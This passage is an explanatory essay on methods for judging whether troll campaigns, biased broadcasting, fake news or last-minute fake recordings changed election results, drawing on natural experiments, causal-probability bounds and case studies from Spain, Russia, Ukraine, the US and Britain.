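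*Using a natural experiment to estimate the electoral consequences of terrorist attacks* covers eight ETA attacks between 1989 and 1997 that happened while large surveys were under way. On average, the attacks made people more inclined to vote, but there was no sign that they changed support for the governing party. That average would have been a poor guide to the Madrid bombings, because it would have suggested that they did the government little harm.

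### Days off at the troll factory

Early ballots help when the event has a single date. An operation that runs for two years has no clear "before" period, so researchers need interruptions in it. Douglas Almond, Xinming Du and Alana Vogel of Columbia University found them in Russian public holidays, which the Internet Research Agency's employees took off from their shifts at an office in St Petersburg.

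Troll activity normally rises and falls with American news, so its effects are hard to separate from those of the campaign itself. Russian holidays such as Victory Day and Defender of the Fatherland Day help because their dates are set by Russian law and have nothing to do with American politics. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* analysed 2.9 million English-language tweets that Twitter had attributed to the Internet Research Agency, and found that the number fell by about 35 percent on Russian holidays. Cold weather in St Petersburg also reduced it, though by much less, and local hockey games made no difference.

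This first step is convincing. The fall occurs on the holiday itself, with no decline in the days before, and remains after controlling for weekday, month and year. It does not appear in the smaller sets of Russian accounts that Twitter identified later, possibly because other people ran them.

The researchers next looked at PredictIt, a market where Americans bet on elections. A contract that pays a dollar if the Republican wins and trades at 52 cents implies a 52 percent chance of a Republican victory. On Russian holidays between November 2014 and November 2016, the Republican's implied chance was about 0.9 points lower than on surrounding days, and the Democrat's was higher by about the same amount. An older and much smaller market, run by the University of Iowa, showed a similar pattern. American holidays had no such effect.

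The odds fell by about 1 point when trolling fell by about a third. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that stopping the trolls altogether would have moved the odds by 3 points. The researchers mention this estimate but do not rely on it, because the exclusion restriction probably fails. Employees who were off Twitter that day were presumably off Facebook and Instagram too, so the calculation would attribute the effect of all the agency's work to its tweets. The estimated effect of the holiday itself (the reduced form) does not have this problem.

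#### From odds to votes

A 3-point change in a candidate's chance of winning is much less than a 3-point change in the vote. Suppose the market expects a lead of $m$ points and the forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The chance of winning is then

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Near an even race, each point of lead adds about $0.4/\sigma$ to the probability. If $\sigma$ is 6 points, a 1-point change in the odds corresponds to a change in the expected lead of about 0.15 points, and a 3-point change to about 0.45. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77.

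Even this conversion overstates the effect, because it assumes that the odds moved in line with the votes people would cast in November. A holiday removed a third of a single day's trolling. If that shifted the probability by a lasting point, a full day of trolling would shift it by about 3 points and a month by about 90, which is absurd. The odds also peaked on the holiday and then fell back. If the effect is real, the most likely explanation is that some traders read Twitter, found it slightly less favourable to Republicans that day, and bet accordingly. That would mean the holiday affected traders' moods, with no clear implication for voters.

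The betting analysis also provides no information about the autumn campaign, because every holiday in it fell in or before June 2016, before either party had formally nominated a candidate. Russia has no federal holiday between 12 June and 4 November, and the researchers had to drop 4 November 2016 because the betting data ended too soon afterwards.

#### Fifteen holidays

The analysis has 315 daily observations, grouped into 15 windows of 21 days, one around each holiday. Some of the windows overlap (1 May and 9 May are both holidays). The number of windows matters for the estimate, not the number of days.

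An average fall of 0.9 points over 15 holidays is 13.5 points in total. If the Republican's chance fell by 5 points on just two or three of those holidays, that would account for most of the total, and there was plenty of American news that could have caused such falls. Republicans held their Nevada caucuses on 23 February 2016 and voted in four more states on 8 March, both Russian holidays. The count of 15 is also correct only if it includes 1 January, which the paper elsewhere says it excludes because Americans have the day off too.

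To allow for the small number of holidays, the researchers redrew their sample 1,000 times to see how much the estimate varied, and it remained statistically significant. But resampling can only draw on the 15 holidays that took place. A useful further test would be to shift the whole set of dates by a few days or weeks, many times over, and count how often the false holidays produced a gap as large as the real ones did.

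A mistake in an earlier draft has already provided a small version of this test. *Russian Holidays Predict Troll Activity 2015-2017* (Almond, Du and Vogel, 2020) placed Defender of the Fatherland Day on 25 February, two days late. Correcting the date made the effects stronger, as one would expect if they were real. However, the researchers looked at several outcomes, and holidays had no detectable effect on the general mood of English-language tweets, on share prices or on the odds for the 2020 election (for which they had only eight holidays, all extremely early). The draft called the betting evidence "suggestive", which still seems about right.

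### Retweets that predicted the polls

A better-known result about the same trolls appeared in 2019. Damian Ruck, a researcher at the University of Bristol, and colleagues compared weekly retweets of the agency's posts with Donald Trump's standing in the polls. Their method, vector autoregression, predicts each series from the recent past of both. For the polls, the equation is

$$P_t = a + \sum_{k} b_k P_{t-k} + \sum_{k} c_k R_{t-k} + e_t ,$$

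where $P_t$ is Trump's support in week $t$, $R_t$ is the number of retweets and $k$ counts the weeks back. If the $c_k$ differ from zero, knowing last week's retweets improves the forecast of this week's polls. A second equation swaps the two series and tests whether polls predict retweets.

*Internet Research Agency Twitter activity predicted 2016 U.S. election polls* (Ruck, 2019) reported that retweets of the agency's tweets predicted polls about a week ahead, but not the reverse. Every 25,000 additional retweets was associated with a gain of about one percent for Trump in the polls. The Washington Post pointed out that this is only about 10 more retweets per week for each of the agency's tweets.

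The figure is hard to believe as a causal effect. About 137 million Americans voted in 2016, so one percent of them is 1.37 million people, or 55 voters for every retweet. News headlines presented the result less carefully than the study, which calls such an influence unlikely "in isolation" and describes its test as one of "prediction, not causality", in passages quoted by Reason's *No, Russian Bots Didn't Cause Trump's Poll Numbers To Increase 1 Percent* (2019).

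A common cause can make retweets change before polls if it affects retweets faster, so the retweets coming first is weaker evidence for the causal reading than it seems. The Republican convention in July 2016, which Reason singles out because both series jumped around it, could have been such a cause. Trump's supporters would have retweeted enthusiastic posts that evening, including some written in St Petersburg. Pollsters needed days to interview people and publish, so the convention's effect on opinion would have shown up in polls about a week later. Retweets would then predict polls, but not the reverse, even if no Russian tweet had influenced any voter.

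Ruck's team controlled for the popularity of Trump's own Twitter account, which captures some of this enthusiasm, but could not control for what people saw on television. The agency may also have planned its busiest days around news it knew was coming. Its accounts were very active on 6 October 2016, according to research by Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren described in Courthouse News, and WikiLeaks published the first of John Podesta's emails the next day. An increase in trolling just before a damaging story will predict a fall in the target's support whether or not the trolling contributes to the fall.

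Retweets measure how the audience responded, whereas a Russian public holiday affects only how much the trolls produced. The holiday design is therefore a better way to look for the trolls' effect, despite its weaknesses. Its estimate could be a coincidence, but a surge of American enthusiasm for Trump could not have changed the dates of Russian holidays such as Victory Day.

Ruck notes in The World that the trolls' activity predicted Trump's support but not Hillary Clinton's, although much of the material attacked her. If that pattern were causal, each point Trump gained would have moved the margin by one point instead of two, because Clinton would not have lost support. Ruck suggests that the trolls mostly reached conservatives who would never have voted for Clinton, and says that nobody knows whether the trolls affected the outcome.

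### Russian television across the border

Differences in location can separate exposed from unexposed voters for longer than differences in timing. In 2014, analogue signals from Russian transmitters still reached parts of north-eastern Ukraine, but because of the terrain, one settlement could receive Russian channels clearly while its neighbour could not receive them at all. *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Peisakhin and Rozenas, 2018) compared how such places voted in Ukraine's presidential and parliamentary elections that year, after Russia had annexed Crimea and while war was beginning in the east.

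On average, places with a Russian television signal gave more support to pro-Russian parties and candidates. A survey of individual voters showed the same pattern, and it indicated that the broadcasts had changed people's attitudes rather than just bringing more pro-Russian voters to the polls. But while people who had previously supported pro-Russian candidates moved further in that direction, those who were already hostile to Russia either did not respond or moved away.

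The split limits where anyone can apply the result. Suppose a broadcast shifts the margin by 4 points towards the pro-Russian side among sympathisers and by 2 points away from it among everyone else. In a border region where 70 percent are sympathisers, the net effect is

$$0.7 \times 4 - 0.3 \times 2 = 2.2 \text{ points}.$$

In a country where 30 percent are, it is $0.3 \times 4 - 0.7 \times 2 = -0.2$, a slight loss. The area that Peisakhin and Rozenas studied had historically favoured pro-Russian candidates, so the effect might not even have the same direction in Kyiv or Lviv. Trust in Russian television also differed between regions. In a survey that openDemocracy reported, 62 percent of people in Donetsk, Luhansk and Kharkiv trusted Russia's Channel One at least somewhat, compared with 30 percent of adults across Ukraine, excluding Crimea.

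As usual with this design, neighbouring settlements may have differed in ways other than reception, but the more important problem here is that the difference in votes reflects years of viewing. Because reception depends on terrain, a village with good reception in 2014 had probably had it for many years, and its residents had been watching Russian news, films and talk shows throughout. In July 2014, Russia's Channel One broadcast an invented story that Ukrainian soldiers had crucified a small boy in Sloviansk. Comparing villages with and without a signal in the October election would capture the effect of that story along with everything else the channels had shown. Even comparing the change in votes between the May and October elections would capture the effect of five months of broadcasts.

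Other studies of broadcasting share this limitation, and they show how large the effects of long exposure can be. Before Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, NTV was the only national channel independent of the government, and about three quarters of the population could receive it. In *Media and Political Persuasion*, Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011) estimated that access to NTV reduced the vote for Unity, the government party, by 8.9 percentage points, raised the opposition's vote by 6.3 and lowered turnout by 3.8. Unity was only a few months old, so voters probably felt little loyalty to it.

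The effect on individual viewers is less certain. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018) reanalyses the NTV data and estimates that the channel dissuaded about 75 percent of the viewers who would otherwise have voted for Unity, but won over only about 21 percent of potential recruits to an opposition party. The effect against Unity was much stronger among people who were more inclined to watch NTV. The average effect can therefore differ greatly between kinds of viewer, even for the same channel and election.

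Cable television in the United States produced smaller shifts. Fox News reached some towns before the 2000 presidential election and others only later, and Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared results in 9,256 of them. According to *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French review of such research, the channel's arrival raised the Republican share of the vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. The estimated effect on the national vote was smaller, at 0.15 to 0.2 points, because most towns did not have the channel yet. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes, while 0.15 percent of the state's vote was about 9,000 ballots. If Florida responded like the rest of the country, the evidence that Fox News decided the election is stronger than the evidence for any fake recording discussed so far. But it concerns a channel that people had been watching for months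 or years rather than a single event.

### What a last-minute fake would require

To study a fake released two days before a vote, researchers need something that separates people by whether they could have encountered it before they decided. A signal map is no use, and there will be no run of holidays to use instead.

The most direct option is to use ballots whose timing is known. Slovakia accepts postal votes from citizens abroad, and in 2023 these had to arrive by the day before the election, so nearly all of them must have been posted before the recording of Michal Šimečka appeared. Someone could in principle repeat Montalvo's calculation with these votes, but emigrants voted very differently from people at home. Šimečka's party won well over half of the postal votes and only 18 percent of the vote overall. With a gap that large, support for the party may well have been changing at a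 different rate among emigrants too, and the party had contested only one earlier parliamentary election, which leaves little to check this against.

Early votes cast inside the country are a more natural comparison, but officials have to record a separate total for each day. Texas opened early voting only a day before the Talarico videos appeared, so a single total for all early votes would mix ballots from before and after. Daily totals would preserve ballot secrecy as long as each covered enough people. Researchers would also need daily totals from past elections, because people who vote on the first morning tend to be older and more partisan than those who wait. The gap between early and late voters can also change from one election to the next, for example if a party tells its supporters to vote in person.

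Where nobody votes early, researchers can use dated survey answers instead of dated ballots, though changing samples and background trends can distort the results, as in any survey interrupted by an event. Where people do vote early, a panel survey strengthens the comparison with early voters. Panel members state their intentions before the last two weeks of the campaign, and afterwards report how they voted and on what day. Researchers can then check whether people who voted after the fake appeared departed from their intentions more than people who voted just before it.

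Random differences in who saw the fake would be better than either. Social media companies create such differences all the time when they test a feature on a random fraction of users. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook ran an experiment with 61 million people, some of whom saw a reminder to vote with pictures of friends who had voted. According to the French review, that version increased turnout by 0.39 percent. Academics can also randomise what people encounter during a campaign, as in the 2024 US experiment described in *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025).

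No ethics board would approve spreading a damaging fake to a random half of the electorate, but a company could introduce a warning label or a block on sharing to a random half of users first and to the rest some hours later, recording who was in each half. Researchers could match that record to a survey or to public voter files, though the files show only whether people voted, not whom they voted for. Comparing people whose feeds happened to differ would not isolate a post's effect, because recommendation systems show a post to the users most likely to react to it. Even a random split would miss any effect that reached both halves through relatives or the evening news.

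## From votes moved to a result changed

At best, studies of exposure, polls or early ballots give the number of votes that an event moved. To find out whether it changed the winner, someone has to compare that number with the margin. Usually nobody has measured it, so analysts build an estimate by multiplying:

$$S = N \times e \times m \times b .$$

Of $N$ voters, a share $e$ came across the material. A share $m$ of those people might change their vote, and the material moves a net share $b$ of these persuadable voters from one leading candidate to the other. The net number of switchers is therefore $S = Nemb$. Each switcher moves the margin by two votes, so the effect on the margin, as a share of all votes, is $2S/N = 2emb$.

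### The 78,000 votes of 2016

Donald Trump won the presidency in 2016 by carrying Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania with a combined lead of 77,744 votes. Hillary Clinton needed all three states to win. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 percent of voters there saw false stories about Clinton, that 10 percent of those people were open to changing their vote, and that the stories moved a net 5 percent of this group from Clinton to Trump. A net one voter in a thousand would have switched.

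| State | Trump's lead in votes | Lead in points | Switchers needed to reverse it | Switchers in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 10,704 | 0.22 | 5,353 | 4,800 |
| Pennsylvania | 44,292 | 0.72 | 22,147 | 6,200 |
| Wisconsin | 22,748 | 0.77 | 11,375 | 3,000 |

(The figure of 1.2 points for Pennsylvania, which appears in some analyses of the Comey letter, comes from an early count.)

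If these guesses are right, the stories added 0.2 points to Trump's margin, which was not enough to decide any of the three states, though it was close in Michigan. If we double the first two guesses, to 40 and 20 percent, the effect rises to 0.8 points, and Clinton would have won all three states without the stories. Nobody has data good enough to tell which guesses are closer to the truth.

The total of 78,000 is a misleading threshold. Fewer than 39,000 switchers would have been enough, but only if they had lived in exactly the right places. A national story's effect in Pennsylvania would not be limited to the votes needed to reverse the result there. A uniform shift just large enough to reverse Wisconsin would change the margin by about 107,000 votes across the three states and by more than a million nationwide.

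Analysts also tend to use the wrong $m$. It should be the share of persuadable voters among people who saw the material, but surveys more often give the share in the whole electorate. The two can differ a lot. For example, strong Republicans received most of the Russian tweets that Eady and colleagues studied. If only 4 percent of the exposed voters were open to switching, the effect in the first example falls from 0.2 points to 0.08.

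### Borrowing an effect from television

The hardest input to find is $b$. In a calculation published in 2017, the economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow took it from research on television advertising. They collected 156 false articles that circulated in the three months before the 2016 election. The 115 that favoured Trump were shared 30.3 million times on Facebook, and the 41 that favoured Clinton 7.6 million times.

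To convert shares into readers, the researchers asked 1,208 adults after the election whether they remembered particular headlines. About 15 percent said they remembered the average false headline, but about 14 percent said they remembered headlines the researchers had invented, so most of this apparent exposure was false memory. The researchers estimated the true difference at 1.2 percentage points for an article with an average of 386,000 shares. Scaling this up to all 38 million shares gives 1.14 articles read and remembered per adult.

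One extra television advertisement changes vote shares by about 0.02 percentage points, according to a study that Allcott and Gentzkow cite. If a false article is as persuasive as an advertisement, the articles in their collection changed vote shares by a few hundredths of a point at most. Subtracting the pro-Clinton articles from the pro-Trump ones leaves about 0.7 articles per adult. Those would have raised Trump's vote share by 0.014 points, or his margin by about 0.03 points if the votes came from Clinton. An article would need to be nearly 30 times as persuasive as an advertisement to account for Trump's margin in Wisconsin.

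This argument depends mostly on comparing a false story with an advertisement, which is only a benchmark. Allcott and Gentzkow point out that news of the Pope endorsing Trump would, if true, be far more surprising than anything in a campaign advertisement. The effect could also be larger than estimated because their count misses stories that people saw and forgot, and the survey's sampling error alone allows for more than twice as many remembered articles. It could be smaller because many readers of pro-Trump stories already supported Trump. Allcott and Gentzkow declined to give a view on whether false news had decided the election.

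Experiments on real campaigns suggest that very small effects are normal. In these experiments, a campaign contacts a random selection of voters, and researchers compare them with voters it didn't contact. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) is the meta-analysis of 49 field experiments that Guess, Nyhan and Reifler cite. It combines 40 earlier experiments with nine new ones, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold. The average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero in both sets.

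There were two exceptions. Advertising a few months before an election changed people's minds, but the effect wore off by election day, as Mother Jones reported. The other was Working America, a labour organisation that ran experiments to find which voters responded to its canvassers, then focused on similar voters. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than ordinary targeting, according to Kalla and Broockman. The average effect can therefore be zero even when the effect on a well-chosen group is large.

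The effect of a fake released two days before a vote has no time to wear off, but by then most people have made up their minds. Canvassers mostly repeat a case that voters have already heard, whereas a convincing fake confession would be news to them. An effect near zero is a sensible starting assumption for one more leaflet or advertisement, but it is less reliable for a believable scandal, whose effect campaigns can't ethically test.

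### Measuring both factors

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand did a more careful version of the multiplication for Covid-19 vaccines, described in MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). They showed 130 headlines to thousands of people in randomised experiments and measured the change in their intention to get vaccinated. They used those results and other people's ratings of the headlines to predict the effect of 13,206 links that had been popular on Facebook in early 2021. They took the number of users who had viewed each link from Facebook's data.

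According to CIDRAP, a health news service at the University of Minnesota, posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false had 8.7 million views among 233 million American users, or 0.037 views per user. False claims about the vaccine lowered the intention to get it by about 1.5 percentage points. Multiplying the two gives a drop of 0.056 points per user, close to the study's estimate of 0.05.

Vaccine-sceptical posts that nobody had flagged were less persuasive per view than flagged posts, but they had hundreds of millions of views. They lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 2.28 percentage points per user, 46 times as much as the flagged posts did. One *Chicago Tribune* headline, about a doctor who died two weeks after vaccination, had more than six times as many views as all the flagged posts together.

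*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content but is rarely tens of times more persuasive. Someone investigating a fake recording should therefore probably put more effort into estimating how many people it reached, including those who heard about it only from the news, than into estimating how convincing it was.

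For an election, the same method would need view counts by state and party, which platforms seldom release. It would also need an estimate of how changes in survey answers translate into changes in behaviour. If 2.28 percent of 233 million users lost the intention to get vaccinated, that would be 5.3 million people, but the researchers' exploratory estimate of lost vaccinations was at most 3 million. Experiments on AI persuasion can supply values for $b$, but most of them don't show how a change in survey answers affects votes.

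### The probability that an event was decisive

Each input is uncertain, so the result should be a range of possible effects. The simplest way to express one is a bell curve for the net effect on the margin, $\Delta$, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability that $\Delta$ exceeds the winner's margin $M_1$, which would make the event decisive, is

$$P(\Delta > M_1) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{M_1 - \mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

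Suppose the best estimate of the event's effect is 0.2 points in the winner's favour, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A margin of 0.1 points is 0.33 standard deviations below that estimate, so the probability that the event was decisive is 63 percent. Wisconsin's margin of 0.77 points is 1.9 standard deviations above it, so the probability is 3 percent. For a margin of 5 points, like that in Slovakia in 2023, the probability is practically zero.

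The next table keeps the best estimate at 0.2 points and changes only the standard deviation.

| Standard deviation of the effect | Margin of 0.1 | Margin of 0.77 | Margin of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84% | practically nil | practically nil |
| 0.3 | 63% | 3% | practically nil |
| 1 | 54% | 28% | practically nil |
| 2 | 52% | 39% | 0.8% |

In the middle column, the probability rises from 3 to 39 percent even though there is no new evidence about the event. An analyst who knows less about the effect will give a higher probability that it decided a fairly close race. Two experts can agree on the most likely effect and still disagree by a factor of ten about whether the event was decisive. Anyone who publishes such a probability should also publish the assumed spread.

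The probability also depends on the shape of the curve. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 makes an effect of 2 points almost impossible. Someone who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the fake had an effect of about 2 points would put the probability that it changed the result in Wisconsin at about 8 percent instead of 3.

Applying the formula to the whole 2016 election requires another assumption about how the effect varied between states. The probability that the effect was large enough to change the state's result is 47 percent for Michigan, 4 percent for Pennsylvania and 3 percent for Wisconsin. If the effect was the same everywhere, one large enough for Wisconsin was also large enough for the other two, so the probability that it changed who became president is 3 percent. If the effects in the three states were unrelated, the probabilities multiply to about 0.06 percent.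 The true probability is probably closer to 3 percent, since the three states have similar electorates and shared much of the same news.

People often treat a surprising result as evidence of a large effect, but it is very weak evidence. Suppose forecasts of the margin usually miss with a standard deviation of $s$ for reasons unrelated to the event, and the actual margin is $u$ points higher than expected. If both uncertainties follow bell curves, the best estimate of the effect rises from $\mu$ to

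$$\mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + s^2}\, u .$$

With $\sigma = 0.3$ and $s = 5$, a surprise of 5 points raises the estimate by only 0.02 points. Ordinary forecasting error is so much larger than the likely effect that it accounts for nearly all of the surprise. Only someone who already thought effects of several points were plausible should change their mind much; with $\sigma = 2$, for example, the same surprise adds 0.7 points.

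### Many decisive causes at once

In the first column of the table, the probability moves towards 50 percent as the uncertainty grows. The same is true of any event whose effect is large or uncertain compared with the margin. Even an event with an expected effect of zero, which could be bad weather, a candidate's cold or a delayed train, has a 37 percent chance of being decisive if the margin is 0.1 points and the standard deviation is 0.3.

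George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes, a margin small enough for many causes to have been decisive. Jonathan Wand and colleagues estimated in 2001 that a confusing ballot in Palm Beach County had led more than 2,000 supporters of Al Gore to vote for Pat Buchanan by mistake. Ralph Nader, running to Gore's left, won more than 97,000 votes in the state, and Gore needed only a small net gain from them. The arrival of Fox News on local cable may have gained Bush several thousand votes. Each of these causes can be called decisive, because each claim compares the actual election with a different imaginary one. The causes don't have to divide a single total between them, so proving one claim doesn't refute the others.

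A fake recording can decide a close election while influencing very few voters. In a race won by 537 votes, it could have been decisive even if it moved only one voter in 20,000. Voters who hear that a recording was "decisive" may therefore overestimate its influence.

Two fakes can together change the winner even if removing just one of them would not have changed the result. Suppose a candidate would have won by 1 point, but two fakes each cut the candidate's margin by 2 points, so the candidate loses by 3. Without either one of the fakes, the candidate would still have lost by 1 point. An investigation that takes one item at a time would conclude that neither changed the result, so it may have to treat the whole influence operation as the event.

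### The probability of necessity

The bell curve requires an estimate of $\Delta$. Another approach uses only wins and losses across many elections. Let $x$ mean that a late fake appeared and $y$ that its target lost, with $x'$ and $y'$ for the opposites. Write $y'_{x'}$ for the statement that the target would have won if there had been no fake. The probability of necessity is then

$$PN = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y),$$

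or in words, the probability that the target would otherwise have won, given that the fake appeared and the target lost. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, worked out how much data can reveal about this number. Data seldom determine it exactly, but they do set limits.

Let $d_1$ be the rate of defeat with a fake and $d_0$ the rate without. If there is no confounding, the limits are

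$$\max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d_0}{d_1}\right) \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{1 - d_0}{d_1}\right) .$$

In the imaginary experiment, candidates lost 55 of every 100 elections after a fake and 50 of every 100 without one. The lower limit is still 9 percent, and the upper limit is 0.50/0.55, or 91 percent.

The lower limit equals $1 - 1/RR$, where $RR = d_1/d_0$ is the relative risk. The probability of necessity equals this limit if fakes never help their targets, an assumption that statisticians call monotonicity. A cause that more than doubles the risk must have a probability of necessity above 50 percent, and Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used this threshold to decide legal responsibility. To meet this threshold, a late fake would have to raise the target's risk of defeat from 40 percent to more than 80 percent.

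#### An example with confounding

People who make fakes choose their targets, and they may prefer candidates who are already in trouble. Suppose the records of 100 elections look like this.

| | Target lost | Target won | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake appeared | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| No fake | 24 | 36 | 60 |

Candidates lost 80 percent of the time with a fake and 40 percent of the time without one, so the relative risk is 2. The probability of necessity would be at least 50 percent under the simple formula.

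Now suppose that an experiment has somehow shown that, with no fakes anywhere, 50 of the 100 candidates would have lost. The 60 who faced no fake account for 24 of those defeats, so the other 26 must come from the 40 who did face one. These candidates were much weaker to begin with. Tian and Pearl's general limits, which allow for confounding, are

$$\max\!\left[0,\; \frac{P(y) - P(y_{x'})}{P(x,y)}\right] \le PN \le \min\!\left[1,\; \frac{P(y'_{x'}) - P(x',y')}{P(x,y)}\right] .$$

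The lower limit is (0.56 − 0.50)/0.32, or 19 percent, and the upper limit is (0.50 − 0.36)/0.32, or 44 percent.

Counting candidates gives the same answer. Of the 40 who faced a fake, 32 lost and 26 would have lost without it. If fakes never helped anyone, they caused the other 6 of the 32 defeats. But 14 of the 40 would have won without a fake, so fakes could have caused as many as 14 defeats if all 8 winners won only because of a fake. Even under this extreme assumption, fakes caused about 44 percent of the defeats, which is less than the 50 percent that the simple formula gave as a minimum.

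The example depends on the figure of 50 defeats, which no experiment can supply because nobody can withhold fakes from elections at random. Statisticians are still looking for ways to narrow the limits with other information. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026), for instance, uses incomplete knowledge of how the variables affect one another to rule out some possibilities.

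For elections, the most useful extra information is the margin, which the table of wins and losses omits, so all 32 defeated candidates have the same limits of 19 and 44 percent, however badly they lost. The probability that $\Delta$ exceeds the margin is also a probability of necessity, but for a single election. It is more precise than the table's limits because it adds a model of how votes moved, and it is only as reliable as that model.

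Tian and Pearl also define a probability of sufficiency, the chance that a cause would produce the result in cases where neither occurred. The Palm Beach ballot was very probably necessary for Bush's victory in Florida, but a similar ballot would have changed almost no other presidential election. Sufficiency matters more than necessity to a legislator who wants to know how dangerous late fakes are in general.

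### Rerunning the climate

Climate scientists face a similar question about heatwaves and floods, and can answer it much better. They run a climate model thousands of times with today's greenhouse gases and thousands of times without the gases people have added, then count how often an event at least as extreme as the real one occurs in each set. In 2016, Alexis Hannart, Judea Pearl and colleagues connected this practice with the theory of necessary and sufficient causes.

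Suppose a heatwave occurs in 400 of 10,000 runs with the added gases and in 100 of 10,000 without. The relative risk is 4, so the probability of necessity is at least 75 percent, and exactly 75 if added gases never prevent such a heatwave. Under the same assumption the probability of sufficiency is

$$\frac{0.04 - 0.01}{1 - 0.01} \approx 0.03 .$$

The heatwave would probably not have happened without the gases, but the gases alone would probably cause one in only about 3 percent of the years that would otherwise not have had one. Confounding is not a problem, because the scientists decide which simulation runs receive the gases.

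Climate models contain equations for how gases trap heat, and scientists can check the models against a long record of temperatures around the world. Election forecasters also run thousands of simulations, but their models have no equation for how a fake recording changes a voter's mind. The modeller has to enter the effect by hand, perhaps as 0.2 points. The results then reflect that assumption, so running more simulations adds no evidence about the recording's effect.

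A climate study covers all heatwaves above some temperature, while an election dispute concerns one result with a known margin. In a race that forecasters expect to be tied, with a typical error of 6 points, an event worth 0.2 points raises the winner's chance from 50 to 51.3 percent. That puts the lower limit on the probability of necessity at 2.6 percent. Most simulated victories are by several points, so removing the event would not reverse them. But once the count shows a margin of 0.1 points, the same event has a better than even chance of having been decisive.

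### From an average to one election

The political scientist Dov Levin has gone further than most in applying an average effect to individual elections. *Does foreign meddling in elections matter?* (Levin 2017) summarises a study of 117 occasions between 1946 and 2000 when the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) tried to help one side in another country's election. These made up about one in nine competitive national elections for the executive. The methods included secret funding, threats, promises of aid, and releasing damaging information, true or false. On average, intervention raised the favoured side's vote share by about 3 percentage points.

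In the underlying analysis, published in 2016, Levin compared elections with and without intervention across 121 countries, controlling for economic growth, the previous result, the number of parties and other influences. The main estimate was 3.2 points, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.8 to 5.6. The estimates were 5.4 points for open interventions and 2.3 for covert ones, but the interval for covert ones, about −0.5 to 5, includes zero.

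One objection is that great powers may back candidates who would win anyway. Levin replies that likely winners usually refuse foreign help, and the results held up when Levin compared only elections with similar prior conditions. This reduces the concern but doesn't remove it, because a government deciding whom to help has information that no dataset records. According to a Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) review of Levin's later book, it is extremely difficult for any study, including Levin's, to separate the effects of intervention from other influences on the vote.

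Levin then asks what would have happened in particular elections. In Yugoslavia in 2000, the United States openly supported Vojislav Koštunica against President Slobodan Milošević and promised to lift sanctions if Milošević lost. Koštunica won 51.7 percent in the first round. Levin estimates that without the intervention, Koštunica would have led by only 46.5 percent to 43.4, forcing a second round that Milošević would probably have stolen.

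That estimate comes from subtracting roughly the average effect of an open intervention from the real result. Levin's method subtracts the same 2.2 points from the party with covert Soviet support in West Germany in 1972 and in India in 1977. The first intervention counts as decisive and the second doesn't because the West German election was closer, so the verdicts don't measure how well each intervention worked. The West German verdict also depends on an average effect for covert interventions that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

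Levin accepts that effects may vary from case to case, and the conclusion about Yugoslavia depends on how much they vary. Koštunica cleared 50 percent by 1.7 points, so he would have won a first-round majority without the intervention if its effect was less than about a third of the 5.2-point average. If true effects vary around that average with a standard deviation of 5 points, the chance that this one was large enough to give him the majority is about 76 percent. With a standard deviation of 2, it is 96 percent. Levin's study estimates the average but does not report this spread. The claim about Yugoslavia is still plausible, partly because a senior figure in Koštunica's campaign called the foreign support critical, but that evidence comes from the case itself rather than from the average.

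Levin's 3-point estimate would be a poor default for the effect of a fake recording. Few of the interventions Levin studied consisted of one piece of false information, and an intervention such as a promise to end sanctions gives every voter a material reason to change sides. The data also end in 2000, before social media.

### Evidence from inside the case

Historians and political scientists who study single events often use process tracing. They set out the steps by which a cause could have produced the result and look for evidence of each step in documents, dates and testimony. In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera named two useful kinds of test. Failing a hoop test seriously weakens a claim, but passing one proves little. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports a claim, but failing one weakens it only slightly.

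Bayes' rule gives both tests a common form. If $H$ is the claim that the event was decisive and $k$ is a piece of evidence, then

$$\frac{P(H \mid k)}{P(\text{not } H \mid k)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(k \mid H)}{P(k \mid \text{not } H)} .$$

Evidence favors one account over another to the extent that it is more likely if that account is true. Proof that millions of people heard a fake is almost as likely if the fake changed few votes as if it changed many, so it barely affects the odds between those two possibilities.

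A chain of steps also lowers the probability of necessity. Suppose an event could affect the result only through one intermediate step, which investigators know took place. If the two links are independent, the probability of necessity for the whole chain is the product of the probabilities for the links, so two links of 60 percent each give 36 percent. *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) derives limits for such chains when researchers have data on the intermediate step.

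#### The Zinoviev letter

On 25 October 1924, four days before a British general election, the *Daily Mail* published a letter that appeared to come from Grigory Zinoviev, the head of the Communist International in Moscow. It urged British Communists to stir up the working class and prepare for agitation in the army. Britain's first Labour government, led by Ramsay MacDonald, had recently negotiated treaties with the Soviet Union, and opponents used the letter to present the government as a tool of Moscow. Labour lost heavily. The letter was almost certainly a forgery, and many Labour supporters believed for decades that it had caused the party's defeat.

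Britain had no opinion polls until the 1930s, so nobody can estimate the change in voting intentions. The evidence has to come from the sequence of events and the results.

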